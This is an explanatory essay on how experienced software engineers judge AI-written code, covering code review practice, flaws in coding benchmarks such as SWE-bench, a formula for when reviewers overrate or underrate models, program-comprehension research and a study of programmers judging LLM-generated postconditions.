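# How experienced software engineers judge AI-written code, and why they overrate or underrate the models

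## What counts as overrating or underrating a coding model

A coding model is a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and source code to produce more of both) that people use to write, change or explain software. Other people act on the opinions of engineers who work with these models. Companies buy tools because their senior staff like them. Researchers ask engineers to grade model output when they build benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Forecasters listen to engineers when estimating how soon AI will do most programming.

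An engineer overrates a model by judging it to be better than it is on some measure, and underrates it by judging it to be worse. Two people can agree on every fact about a piece of code and still disagree about whether a colleague overrated it, because one is judging it by test results and the other by how easy it will be to maintain next year.

### What the models produce, and who checks it

The smallest thing a coding model produces is a function, a few lines of code that take an input and return a result. A patch is larger and consists of edits to existing files that fix a bug or add a feature. Models also write explanations of what code does or why a fix works. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again, and it often ends by submitting its patch as a pull request. Agents submit pull requests in large numbers.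 *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and a matched human baseline, all opened in public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025.

A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a shared codebase. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, a reviewer sees a description and discussion of the change, its history, the results of automated checks, and a "diff" showing which lines changed (GitHub, *Pull requests*). A maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, then merges the change, asks for revisions or rejects it.

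*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review to Fagan's formal inspections of 1976, which had assigned roles, meetings and written checklists, and which by his account caught up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later researchers found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, and teams stopped holding the meetings. Today a reviewer usually reads the diff alone, after automated checks have built the program and run its tests. According to Kamalı and colleagues, the reviewer mostly judges what a machine could not settle: the design, the naming, the clarity, whether the change meets the requirement, and what it will affect downstream. *Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google that drew on logs of 9 million reviewed changes, describes this lightweight, tool-based style as the norm in industry and open source.

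A reviewer who approves a change in such a review may mean that it is sensible and readable, without having checked that it works. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of their review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the reviews had less to do with defects than people expected.

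Researchers mostly judge a model's code with an automated grader, a program that runs tests and marks the code right or wrong. The best-known example is SWE-bench, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a real issue (a bug report or a request) that developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests: those that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and regression tests, which passed both before and after and check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

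### Three judgements and their yardsticks

"Is the AI any good at coding?" combines at least three questions, and an engineer can get one right and another wrong.

The narrowest judgment is whether one output is correct, or good. Correctness is usually judged by a test suite, but tests can reject correct code and accept wrong code. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a web framework. The issue was that a date widget crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions, so a patch that stops the crash in another sensible way fails. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests that looked too strict, 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of those may still be wrong, since loosening a test can also let bad code through. On tasks whose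 tests had looked fine, forced loosening let 29% of failed patches pass. Weak tests cause the opposite error. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that one in five patches that SWE-bench counted as solved were wrong, most often because the logic was wrong or the fix covered only the main case.

Whether code is *good* is harder to determine. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers and found that they turn down many patches that pass the tests. The merge decision is an imperfect measure of quality too, because people merge code for many reasons. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes an analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which the contributor's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the odds of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, in which the merge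 was a weak indicator of the quality of the code that followed.

A second question is how able the model is across many tasks. This is measured by a benchmark score, which has all the faults of the underlying tests and some of its own. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had already screened for quality, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The audit covered tasks that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, so the rate for the whole set is surely lower. A worse problem for measuring ability is that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, because that material was in their training data. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating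 that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In the eight months before that, the best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An engineer whose opinion of a model differs from its benchmark score by ten points is therefore not obviously wrong.

Developers who prefer code that passes fewer tests are not always overrating it. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had three models build a program that reconstructs a family tree of species from DNA. DeepSeek's best attempt passed five of seven tests, and none of Claude's passed more than three. They then asked ten developers which model's code they would choose if they had to work on it, and six picked Claude's. Ten is a very small sample, but even the same result from a thousand developers would not show that they had overrated Claude, because the tests measured whether the program worked and the developers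 were asked which code they would rather work on.

The third judgement is about usefulness, or how much the model helps with one's own work. The natural way to measure this is to give developers real tasks, allow AI on a random half, and compare the times. METR (2026) ran such an experiment and concluded that its new data were unreliable, chiefly because more developers now declined to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably biased the estimated speed-up downwards. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it impossible to tell how long any single task took.

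These judgements can differ even in ordinary cases. A developer may correctly judge that a patch is wrong, that the model behind it is strong, and that using the model saved no time because checking the patch took as long as writing one would have.

### Two error rates and a crossover

An engineer who judges a single output can err by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a correct one. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong outputs that the engineer accepts. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct outputs that the engineer rejects. The two rates have different denominators, which people often mix up. The one-in-five figure from *SWE-ABS*, for instance, is the share of *accepted* patches that were wrong, so it is neither *a* nor *r*. It depends on how many wrong patches the models submitted as well as on how weak the tests were.

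A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss bugs or reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on hardware designs, some with bugs and some without. One reviewer missed no bugs but rejected 13% of the correct designs. Across all 12, the false rejection rate ranged from 2% to 59%. The paper recommends always reporting missed bugs and false rejections as separate rates, and the advice applies equally to human reviewers.

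Now suppose that a share *p* of a model's outputs is correct. The engineer accepts all of these except the fraction *r*, which contributes (1 − *r*)*p*. The remaining 1 − *p* are wrong, and the engineer accepts a fraction *a* of them, which contributes *a*(1 − *p*). So the share that the engineer judges correct is

*q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

and the error in the rating is

*q* − *p* = *a*(1 − *p*) − *rp*.

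The first term is the bad code the engineer accepted, which raises the rating, and the second is the good code the engineer rejected, which lowers it. They cancel when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *r*). The engineer overrates the model when *p* is below that value and underrates it when *p* is above. The algebra is the same for any kind of judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for AI judges. In its example, *a* is 0.3, *r* is 0.1 and the crossover is at 75%.

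Take an invented engineer who accepts 40% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. The crossover is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

| Outputs that are correct | Outputs judged correct | Error in the rating | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | +30 points | 64% |
| 50% | 65% | +15 points | 31% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | −5 points | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | −10 points | 0% |

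The same person, with the same habits, overrates a model that is right half the time and underrates one that is right nine times in ten. If engineers were too impressed by early coding models and are too dismissive of recent ones, improvement in the models alone would be enough to explain the change.

Some less obvious things follow. The engineer in the table sees a 40-point gap between the two models as a gap of 20, because each extra point of true accuracy raises the rating by only 1 − *a* − *r*, here half a point. If *a* and *r* add up to 1, the ratings carry no information at all. And a correct overall rating is no proof of good judgement. At the crossover this engineer accepts 8 wrong outputs in every 100 and rejects 8 correct ones, gets 16 verdicts wrong, and reports exactly the right score. (With known error rates one can run the formula backwards and correct a rating.)

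An engineer can overrate a model by at most its share of wrong outputs and underrate it by at most its share of correct ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, an engineer can overrate it by at most five points but underrate it by as much as 95. These limits apply only to the score, and the few wrong outputs that engineers accept may still do serious damage.

All of this rests on the strong assumption that *a* and *r* stay the same when the engineer moves from one model to another, or from easy tasks to hard ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this "judge-invariance" and makes it a condition for reusing one set of measured error rates on several models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption to compare reviews of scientific papers, and describes it as plausible but untested. In *RTLReviewBench*, the reviewers'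 average accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on a harder set of designs, so at least one of the rates must have changed. The judges in all three papers are AI models, but it would be surprising if people's rates were more stable.

For the model that is right 90% of the time, harder-to-spot mistakes would have to raise *a* from 0.4 to 0.9 to eliminate the underrating. If the engineer instead rejects less of its correct code, so that *r* drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the model is overrated by about two points with no change in *a*. For strong models, then, whether engineers overrate or underrate them depends mostly on how often they reject correct code, an error that gets less attention than missed bugs.

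The formula applies only to shares of correct outputs, not to time saved. It describes an engineer's opinion of a whole model only if the engineer forms that opinion by counting verdicts on individual outputs, which few people do.

### Three kinds of expert

Researchers use "expert" for people with quite different backgrounds, and there is no reason to expect the same *a* and *r* from all of them.

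"Experienced" often means having many years in the trade. Years are easy to ask about but a rather poor guide to skill. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) cites one study in which performance rose with the first few years of experience and another in which years predicted neither productivity nor quality well. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, surveyed 335 developers and concluded that expertise is specific to particular tasks and that experience does not guarantee it. One of their samples consisted of 86 older developers with a median of 35 years' general experience and a year and a half of experience in Java. On a scale from 1 to 6, the median self-rating in that group was 5 for general expertise and 2 for Java.

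Knowing a particular codebase is different from having general engineering experience. A maintainer knows why an odd-looking line is there and which other parts of the program depend on it, and a brilliant outsider does not. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well. These are correlations, and projects don't assign reviews at random, but they suggest that both kinds of knowledge matter. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI were experienced and trained in the benchmark's rules, but they may never have worked on the projects involved, whereas METR used maintainers.

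Judges also differ in their experience with AI tools, meaning whether they have seen enough model output to know where it tends to fail. Senior engineers don't necessarily have this experience. Most of the ten developers who answered Szych and Schwerk's questions were experienced employees of large companies, yet only three regularly used language models to generate code. An expert judge of AI-written code in a paper could be a maintainer with ten years' experience who has never run an agent, or a developer two years into the job who runs four all day.

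## How an engineer's own understanding of programs guides the judgement

Experienced programmers recognise a new loop as a kind they have met before, rather than working it out from scratch. They guess what the rest of the code will look like and read on to check the guess. This makes them fast. It also means that, before they know whether the code works, they can compare it with the program they expected to see.

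### Plans and conventions

The classic account of how experts understand programs is Soloway and Ehrlich's *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984). It proposes that experts know many programming plans, which are generic fragments of code for common jobs. The plan for adding up a list, for example, is to set a total to zero, loop over the items and add each one to the total. Experts also know "rules of discourse", the conventions for combining plans into programs. For instance, a variable's name should reflect what the variable does, and a program shouldn't contain code that it never uses.

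A reader can use this knowledge in two ways. In top-down comprehension, the reader guesses what the program is for, perhaps from a function's name or the title of a pull request, and looks in the code for plans that would serve that purpose. In bottom-up comprehension, the reader works out what individual statements do and combines them into larger pieces until the purpose is clear. Almost everybody does both, but experts rely more on top-down comprehension. *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) studied expert programmers as they modified a complicated Pascal program. They followed hypotheses, read only the parts they thought relevant to the change, and used bottom-up reading sparingly. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) found that novices reading a simple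 program hardly distinguished between one area and another, while experienced programmers concentrated on the areas that mattered. Those areas contain "beacons", surface features that indicate what the code does. For example, swapping two array elements inside a pair of loops suggests a sort.

To find out how much experts depend on convention, Soloway and Ehrlich asked programmers at different levels to fill in a critical line missing from short programs, some of which followed the usual conventions and some of which broke them. Suppose a loop compares each number in a list with a variable named `max`, and the comparison sign is missing. Almost any programmer would fill in "greater than". But if an earlier line sets `max` to a million, the loop makes sense only as a search for the smallest number, and "greater than" is wrong. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on the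 conventional programs but lost most of that advantage on the unconventional ones. So a good part of what experts know is how people usually write programs, and this knowledge helps only when the code is written that way.

### Where experience hurts

Adelson (1984) had novice and expert programmers study programs and then answer questions about what a program did or how it did it. The novices, who had a more literal picture of the code, did better than the experts on the questions about how a program worked, while the experts had remembered what it did. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) cites the same work as showing that expert programmers are worse than novices at recognising programs they have analysed, and attributes this to experts processing what they read more abstractly.

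One can object that Adelson gave the experts a novice's task. A reviewer looking for bugs has good reason to read for how the code works. The concern is how they read after deciding what a function does, when they have less reason to check how it works.

Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, tested expectations more directly. They asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten short programs, each of which had two or three slightly different versions. People with more years of Python scored higher overall. However, one program filters two lists, prints the results, and then prints the numbers that the *original* lists have in common. For that last line, 22% of participants gave the overlap of the filtered lists, and people with more Python experience were more likely to make this error. This result needs some caution,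 because the paper gives the p-value for the effect of experience as "< 0.5", presumably a misprint for 0.05. One participant said afterwards that the wrong answer had seemed like the next logical step. In another program, the plus sign first adds numbers and then joins text, and the more experienced programmers slowed down more than the others.

A third program counts against the theory. Two of its versions looked like an ordinary factorial and sum but started one or both variables at the wrong value. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to see the ordinary calculation and get the output wrong, but found no such effect. Scores were lowest on the version with the right starting values, probably because it required the hardest mental arithmetic. Some misleading code caused errors regardless of experience. When two blank lines separated the last statement of a loop from the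 rest of the loop, people treated that statement as outside the loop in 59% of answers, against 15% without the blank lines.

These participants were not senior engineers. They averaged seven years of programming experience and two of Python, and most came from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Predicting output also forced them to trace the code. Reviewers can skip that step, so they may rely on expectations more than these participants did. However, *Learning and Teaching Programming* (Robins, Rountree and Rountree, 2003), a review of the research, describes experts as flexible readers who willingly abandon a questionable hypothesis. If that is right, the dangerous code is the code that gives them no reason to question their hypothesis.

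### The solution the reviewer would have written

Reviewers make the same comparison with an imagined program in real reviews. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues observed ten experienced reviewers, most of them recommended by others as great reviewers, during 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers said what they were thinking as they worked. They sometimes compared the change with a version they had imagined, which was either an ideal solution or an *expected* one, meaning what they predicted the author had done. One reviewer formed an expected solution after reading a title about counting "lazy loads" (data fetched only when first needed). He or she predicted that the author would count them per request and log the result, and found exactly that in the code. Another remarked that a change was "pretty much what I expected to see" and approved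 it.

The *ideal* solution is the best version the reviewer can think of, based on experience, good practice and personal taste. *Learning and Teaching Programming* quotes a researcher's view that expertise narrows a programmer's choices to the "best" solutions, which suggests that experts have firm ideals and notice departures from them. They may still accept a departure, as one of the ten reviewers did when he approved a solution he didn't think was better because it solved the problem and added no technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had no ground truth for these changes, so they could not tell whether those that matched the reviewers' expectations were wrong more or less often than the rest.

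Two predictions follow for code from a model. The first is that wrong code will pass if it fits a familiar plan. Here is an invented function that should return the length of the longest run of active days:

```python
def longest_streak(days):
    best = current = 0
    for active in days:
        if active:
            current += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, current)
            current = 0
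    return best
```

The function has a counter that resets, a running maximum, and names that match their roles, which is everything an experienced reader looks for. But it updates `best` only when a streak ends, so it ignores a streak that lasts to the end of the list. Someone active on each of the last thirty days and on no others gets a zero. The last line should return `max(best, current)`. A reader who has recognised the plan knows what the function does, in Adelson's sense, but the mistake is in how the function does it.

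The second prediction is that reviewers will mark down sound code if it isn't what they would have written. This function does the same job:

```python
def longest_streak(days):
    marks = "".join("x" if active else " " for active in days)
    return max(map(len, marks.split()), default=0)
```

The function writes an x for each active day and a space for each inactive one, splits the text at the spaces, and returns the length of the longest piece. It gives the right answer, even for an empty list or one with no active days. Most reviewers would wonder why it uses text to count days, and some would suspect a bug. A reviewer who calls it correct but odd and asks for a plain loop is right about correctness and may well be right about maintenance. Reviewers falsely reject the function only if they judge it to be wrong.

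If both predictions hold, a familiar style raises the false acceptance rate *a* and lowers the false rejection rate *r*, and both changes raise the rating. As an invented example, suppose an engineer has *a* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1 on code in a familiar style, and *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3 on code in an unfamiliar one. Two models are each right 80% of the time, but the first writes in the familiar style and the second in the unfamiliar one. The engineer judges 80% of the first model's outputs correct and 60% of the second's, a gap due entirely to style. The engineer discriminates equally well in both styles, since *a* + *r* is 0.5 in each, but the crossover between overrating and underrating falls from 80% in the familiar style to 40% in the unfamiliar one.

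Research on chess gives some support to the second prediction. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) found that a familiar solution keeps strong players from finding a better but less familiar one, though the effect shrinks as players get stronger. Finding a move is harder than recognising that somebody else's move is good, so the effect on reviewers could be smaller still.

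### Naur's theory of a program

Plans are general knowledge that a programmer can carry from one job to the next. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is about knowledge of one particular program. Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in whose sense people with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world outside, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes. Naur held that no document can fully express this knowledge, because it depends on seeing similarities between situations that nobody can reduce to rules.

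His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and got the full program text, the documentation and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. These additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

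Naur argued that programmers can usually make a change "in many different ways, all correct", but that some of these ways fit the theory of the program while others are patches stuck onto it. Only someone who has the theory can see the difference. He argued that even judging a program's simplicity means comparing its text with other texts that could do the same thing, and those exist only in the programmer's understanding. These imagined alternatives are close to the "ideal" solution of Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, except that a maintainer's ideal draws on knowledge of the project. A maintainer who rejects a patch that passes every test may therefore be seeing a real problem that the tests and an outside expert both miss.

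Other people can't easily check a maintainer's judgement. If the criteria can't be written down, a maintainer with a deep theory of the program and one with a strong habit will give much the same reasons for rejecting a patch. Naur's story suggests a partial test. Group A objected to group B's designs and also produced simpler ones that worked, and a reviewer who can do the same has shown more than a preference. The reviewer's theory can also be out of date, and Naur warned that people who rebuild a theory from the program's text may end up with one that doesn't match the program.

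### When the author is a model

On Naur's view, a reviewer can learn the theory behind a change by working with its author. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that, if Naur is right, a coding agent's model has no way to learn the theory, so the programmer has to build and carry all of it. But the paper rejects Naur's premise, arguing that well-written prose can convey a theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and argues that, because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and run it.

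That argument shows where the theory would have to be for agents to work well, but not that the theory can be captured there. Group B had the code and the documentation and still went wrong. However, Naur's evidence is a handful of cases from his own experience and that of people he knew, all about human readers, and a model might get more out of the same documents than group B did. A reviewer faces the narrower practical question of whether a patch fits the structure of the codebase, whatever its author understood.

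Reviewers do lose a source of evidence when a model writes the code. An odd line written by a person suggests that the person knew something. A game developer interviewed for *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah et al., 2026) said that if a human had written strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", whereas in an AI-written function it would just look strange. Humans wrote all the code in that experiment, although some of it was labelled as AI-written, and the researchers did not measure whether reviewers found the faults. If this attitude is common, reviewers give sound but unusual code less benefit of the doubt when it comes from a model than when it comes from a colleague, which would raise the false rejection rate.

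Fluent code is also somewhat weaker evidence of understanding when a model wrote it. A programmer who has misunderstood a task often writes clumsy code, which warns the reviewer. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) argues that generated code can express the same misunderstanding fluently, which makes such failures unusually hard to notice in ordinary review. This is an argument, not an experimental result. If it is right, reviewers who keep treating fluent code as a sign of understanding will be more likely to accept faulty code from a model than from a person.

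### What experiments with model-written code have tested

The best-tested of these ideas is that people understand code less well when a model has written it for them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant solved one small Java task alone and another with a chat model. The researchers then added bugs to both solutions, such as an off-by-one error or a reversed condition, and asked the participant to find them. They hadn't mentioned this step beforehand, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. On average, participants finished the search 20% faster in code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the bugs. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

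The result fits Naur's view that writing a program builds knowledge that reading it doesn't. It fits the account based on plans equally well, because people's own code uses the plans they would choose. Each task called for a single method, whereas Naur was writing about large systems, where the difference could be much bigger. The researchers supplied the bugs, so the experiment measures how well people understood the code and gives little evidence of whether they would accept a model's own mistakes.

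Oertel and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. In one, with 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent were substantially worse than those who used a chatbot at recalling their own code and saying what parts of it were for. In another, 21 developers understood code about equally well with and without AI.

The evidence that engineers judge model-written code against their own preferred solution is more indirect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers worked on projects they knew well. Every developer asked reported having to modify AI-generated code, and some mentioned conventions, style and needless complexity. Their comments don't show whether the edits improved the code or only made it look more like their own.

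Both predictions about the error rates are still inferences, drawn mostly from experiments on human-written code. Programmers do misjudge model output, as *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found in a study of 86 programmers judging assertions (statements that should be true once a function has run). Whether familiar style causes such errors is a separate question. A direct test would use four versions of each function, correct and wrong, each in a conventional and an unusual style, and ask different engineers whether each version works. The two versions of `longest_streak` above differ in both style and correctness, so they could not separate the two effects. The unusual solutions would also need to be no harder to trace than the conventional ones, because otherwise a reviewer might reject the unusual code only because it was difficult to follow.

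## Why wrong code that looks right gets accepted

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and stops the program with an error if it isn't. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a postcondition might check that no number is smaller than the one before it. Some researchers have proposed that developers review a model's postconditions instead of all its code, because there is much less to read. That only works if developers can tell a correct postcondition from a wrong one. Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres tested whether they can in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers.

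Postconditions suit this kind of experiment because the ground truth is exact. Kaufman and colleagues call a postcondition correct if it never raises an error when the function returns the right answer, and incorrect if it does so for at least one valid input. A correct postcondition can still be weak. For example, one that checks only that the result is a list never raises a false alarm but misses nearly every bug.

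### Accepting is easier than catching

The functions came from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for an earlier study. The researchers kept functions for which the models had produced both a correct postcondition and one with a logic error, and dropped any functions that were trivial or very long. That left 26 functions with two postconditions each. Each postcondition had five versions, four with different kinds of explanatory comment and one with no comment. Each participant judged ten postconditions in an online survey, assuming that the function itself was right.

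Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but caught only 49% of the incorrect ones, so the false rejection rate *r* was 0.26 and the false acceptance rate *a* was 0.51. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they accepted correct postconditions considerably more often than incorrect ones. But they leaned towards accepting, and caught only about as many errors as they would have by flipping a coin. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

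Participants took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an incorrect postcondition, and 123 when they caught the error. For correct postconditions, right and wrong verdicts took about equally long (103 and 108 seconds). Slowing down might not help people catch more errors, because the extra 26 seconds may be a result of spotting the error rather than the cause. Someone who notices something odd will spend time confirming it.

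Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between 74% and 49%. People may be inclined to accept what an AI suggests, or finding an error may be harder than confirming that something is correct. Their experiment can't separate the two, because it had no human-written postconditions for comparison.

### An error that clause-by-clause reading misses

The gap was widest for a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. Given `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, it returns `[2, 3]`. This is the incorrect postcondition, with the variables renamed to make it easier to read:

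```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

A reviewer would naturally check the postcondition against the function's description, one requirement at a time. The function should return the elements shared by both lists, in sorted order and without repeats. The postcondition seems to cover all three requirements because it takes values from the first list that are also in the second, calls `sorted`, and includes `result.count(x) == 1`, which looks like a check for repeats.

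But the last check counts in the wrong list. It tests whether `x` appears exactly once in the function's result, which is true of every shared element when the function works, so it filters nothing out. Suppose the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`. The postcondition goes through the first list, keeps both 1s and drops the 2, which gives `[1, 1]`. Because the two lists differ, the postcondition raises an error even though the function's result is correct.

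Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition caught the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was correct. The two worked examples in the function's description would not have helped. One is the example above, and the other repeats a number in the second list, where it makes no difference. To expose the error, a reader has to think of a case where the first list repeats an element that is also in the second.

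Kaufman and colleagues studied five functions more closely: the three with the largest gaps between the two versions and the two with the smallest.

| Function | Recognised the correct postcondition | Caught the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |

These figures are rough because each postcondition got only about fourteen answers. Still, `match_parens` shows that the wrong version isn't always harder to judge. Some of the false rejections may also come from the question. Participants had to say whether a postcondition accurately described what the function does, and a correct but weak one could reasonably get a "no".

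### Why people don't look for the counterexample

To find out how people reach these verdicts, the researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging postconditions for the five functions, and identified five strategies. The developers compared clauses, as in the example above, or followed the data through the postcondition step by step. They also tried positive examples (an input and result that the postcondition accepts) and negative examples (ones it rejects), and sometimes relied on intuition.

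A negative example exposes the error in `common`. Developers used a negative example in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought a postcondition was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. People seldom look for a counterexample until they suspect an error, and comparing clauses in `common` gives them no reason to suspect one.

Comparing clauses worked well on `any_int`, whose incorrect postcondition left out the requirement that the inputs be integers. One developer noticed the omission at once. So comparing clauses is a good way to find a missing requirement, but a poor way to find one that is present and coded wrongly. The survey data fit this reasonably well. Participants did better on postconditions that checked a value's type or stated an arithmetic equality, which are easy to match with a description. They did somewhat worse on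 "if this, then that" statements, though the evidence for this is weaker.

A simpler explanation for the gap doesn't involve trust in AI. To be sure that a postcondition is correct, a reader would have to rule out counterexamples among all valid inputs. Nobody does that in two minutes, so people stop when they have looked for a while and found nothing wrong. Stopping too early leads to a wrong verdict only when the postcondition is incorrect. When it is correct, the reader gets no sign that the check was careless.

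Developers were least accurate when they relied on intuition, which they did in 12 of the 50 judgements. They got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Overall they were right 78% of the time, whereas the survey figures for the same functions imply about 56%. Explaining a verdict aloud may make people check it more carefully, although ten developers are too few to be sure.

The incorrect postconditions were also slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this did not explain the difference in accuracy. Complexity may matter more in ordinary code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

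### Comments and experience didn't help

Kaufman and colleagues had set out to study how comments affect people's judgment of postconditions. They predicted that a plain-English comment would help, and that how much it helped would depend on its quality. They used four kinds of comment. An exact comment matched the postcondition's meaning, an over-specified one added a requirement, an under-specified one left a requirement out, and an incorrect one did both.

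Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, though people spent about 20 seconds longer when they had one to read. Participants did worst with under-specified comments. They were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The difference in confidence is statistically solid, but the drop in accuracy is less certain. It was significant only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

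An under-specified comment for `common` might say that the result is sorted and contains elements from both lists, without mentioning repeats. A reader who checks the postcondition against that comment isn't prompted to consider repeats, which the incorrect version gets wrong. This explanation is only a guess, because the comments reduced accuracy on correct postconditions as well as incorrect ones.

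In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers an AI-generated solution to a JavaScript problem, with or without comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled it. Comments significantly influenced how much of the solution people adopted, whatever their expertise. Resemblance measures how much people relied on the AI's code, but not whether they should have relied on it.

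Experience made no detectable difference in the postcondition study either. Neither years of programming, Python skill, practice in writing assertions, nor use of language models predicted who would be accurate. But the participants were 27 years old on average, none was older than 42, and most had one to ten years of experience, so the result is weak evidence about engineers with twenty years of experience.

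### What these rates would do to a model's rating

Kaufman and colleagues did not calculate how their error rates would affect judges' opinions of a model. With their rates of *a* = 0.51 and *r* = 0.26, the crossover formula puts the point between overrating and underrating at 0.51/0.77, or about 66%. Judges with these rates would think that a model that is right half the time is right 62% of the time, and that one that is right 90% of the time is right only 72% of the time.

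The bigger problem is that the ratings would span only 23 points, from 51% for a model that got everything wrong to 74% for a perfect one.

Even if these judges accepted every mistake from the model that is right 90% of the time, they would still underrate it by 13 points because they also reject correct code. They would be too hard on a good model, although the paper's title, which calls them poor and overconfident, suggests they are too easily impressed.

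These numbers are not a reliable guide to current coding agents, though. Half of the postconditions that participants saw were wrong, and the researchers chose wrong ones with plausible errors. Newer models make different mistakes, and both rates may change when mistakes are rare. Kaufman and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to newer models because the findings concern human understanding. That is plausible for how people read, but how many errors they catch also depends on what the errors look like.

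### When people can run the code

Survey participants couldn't run anything, but a working engineer can. Running the examples in a function's description would catch many bad postconditions. *DeCon* (2025) reports that such examples exposed 539 of 671 wrong postconditions (80%) that GPT-3.5 had written for HumanEval, and 194 of 275 (71%) from GPT-4. Both rates are well above the 49% that people caught by reading. But running the examples would not catch the error in `common`, because the postcondition passes both of them.

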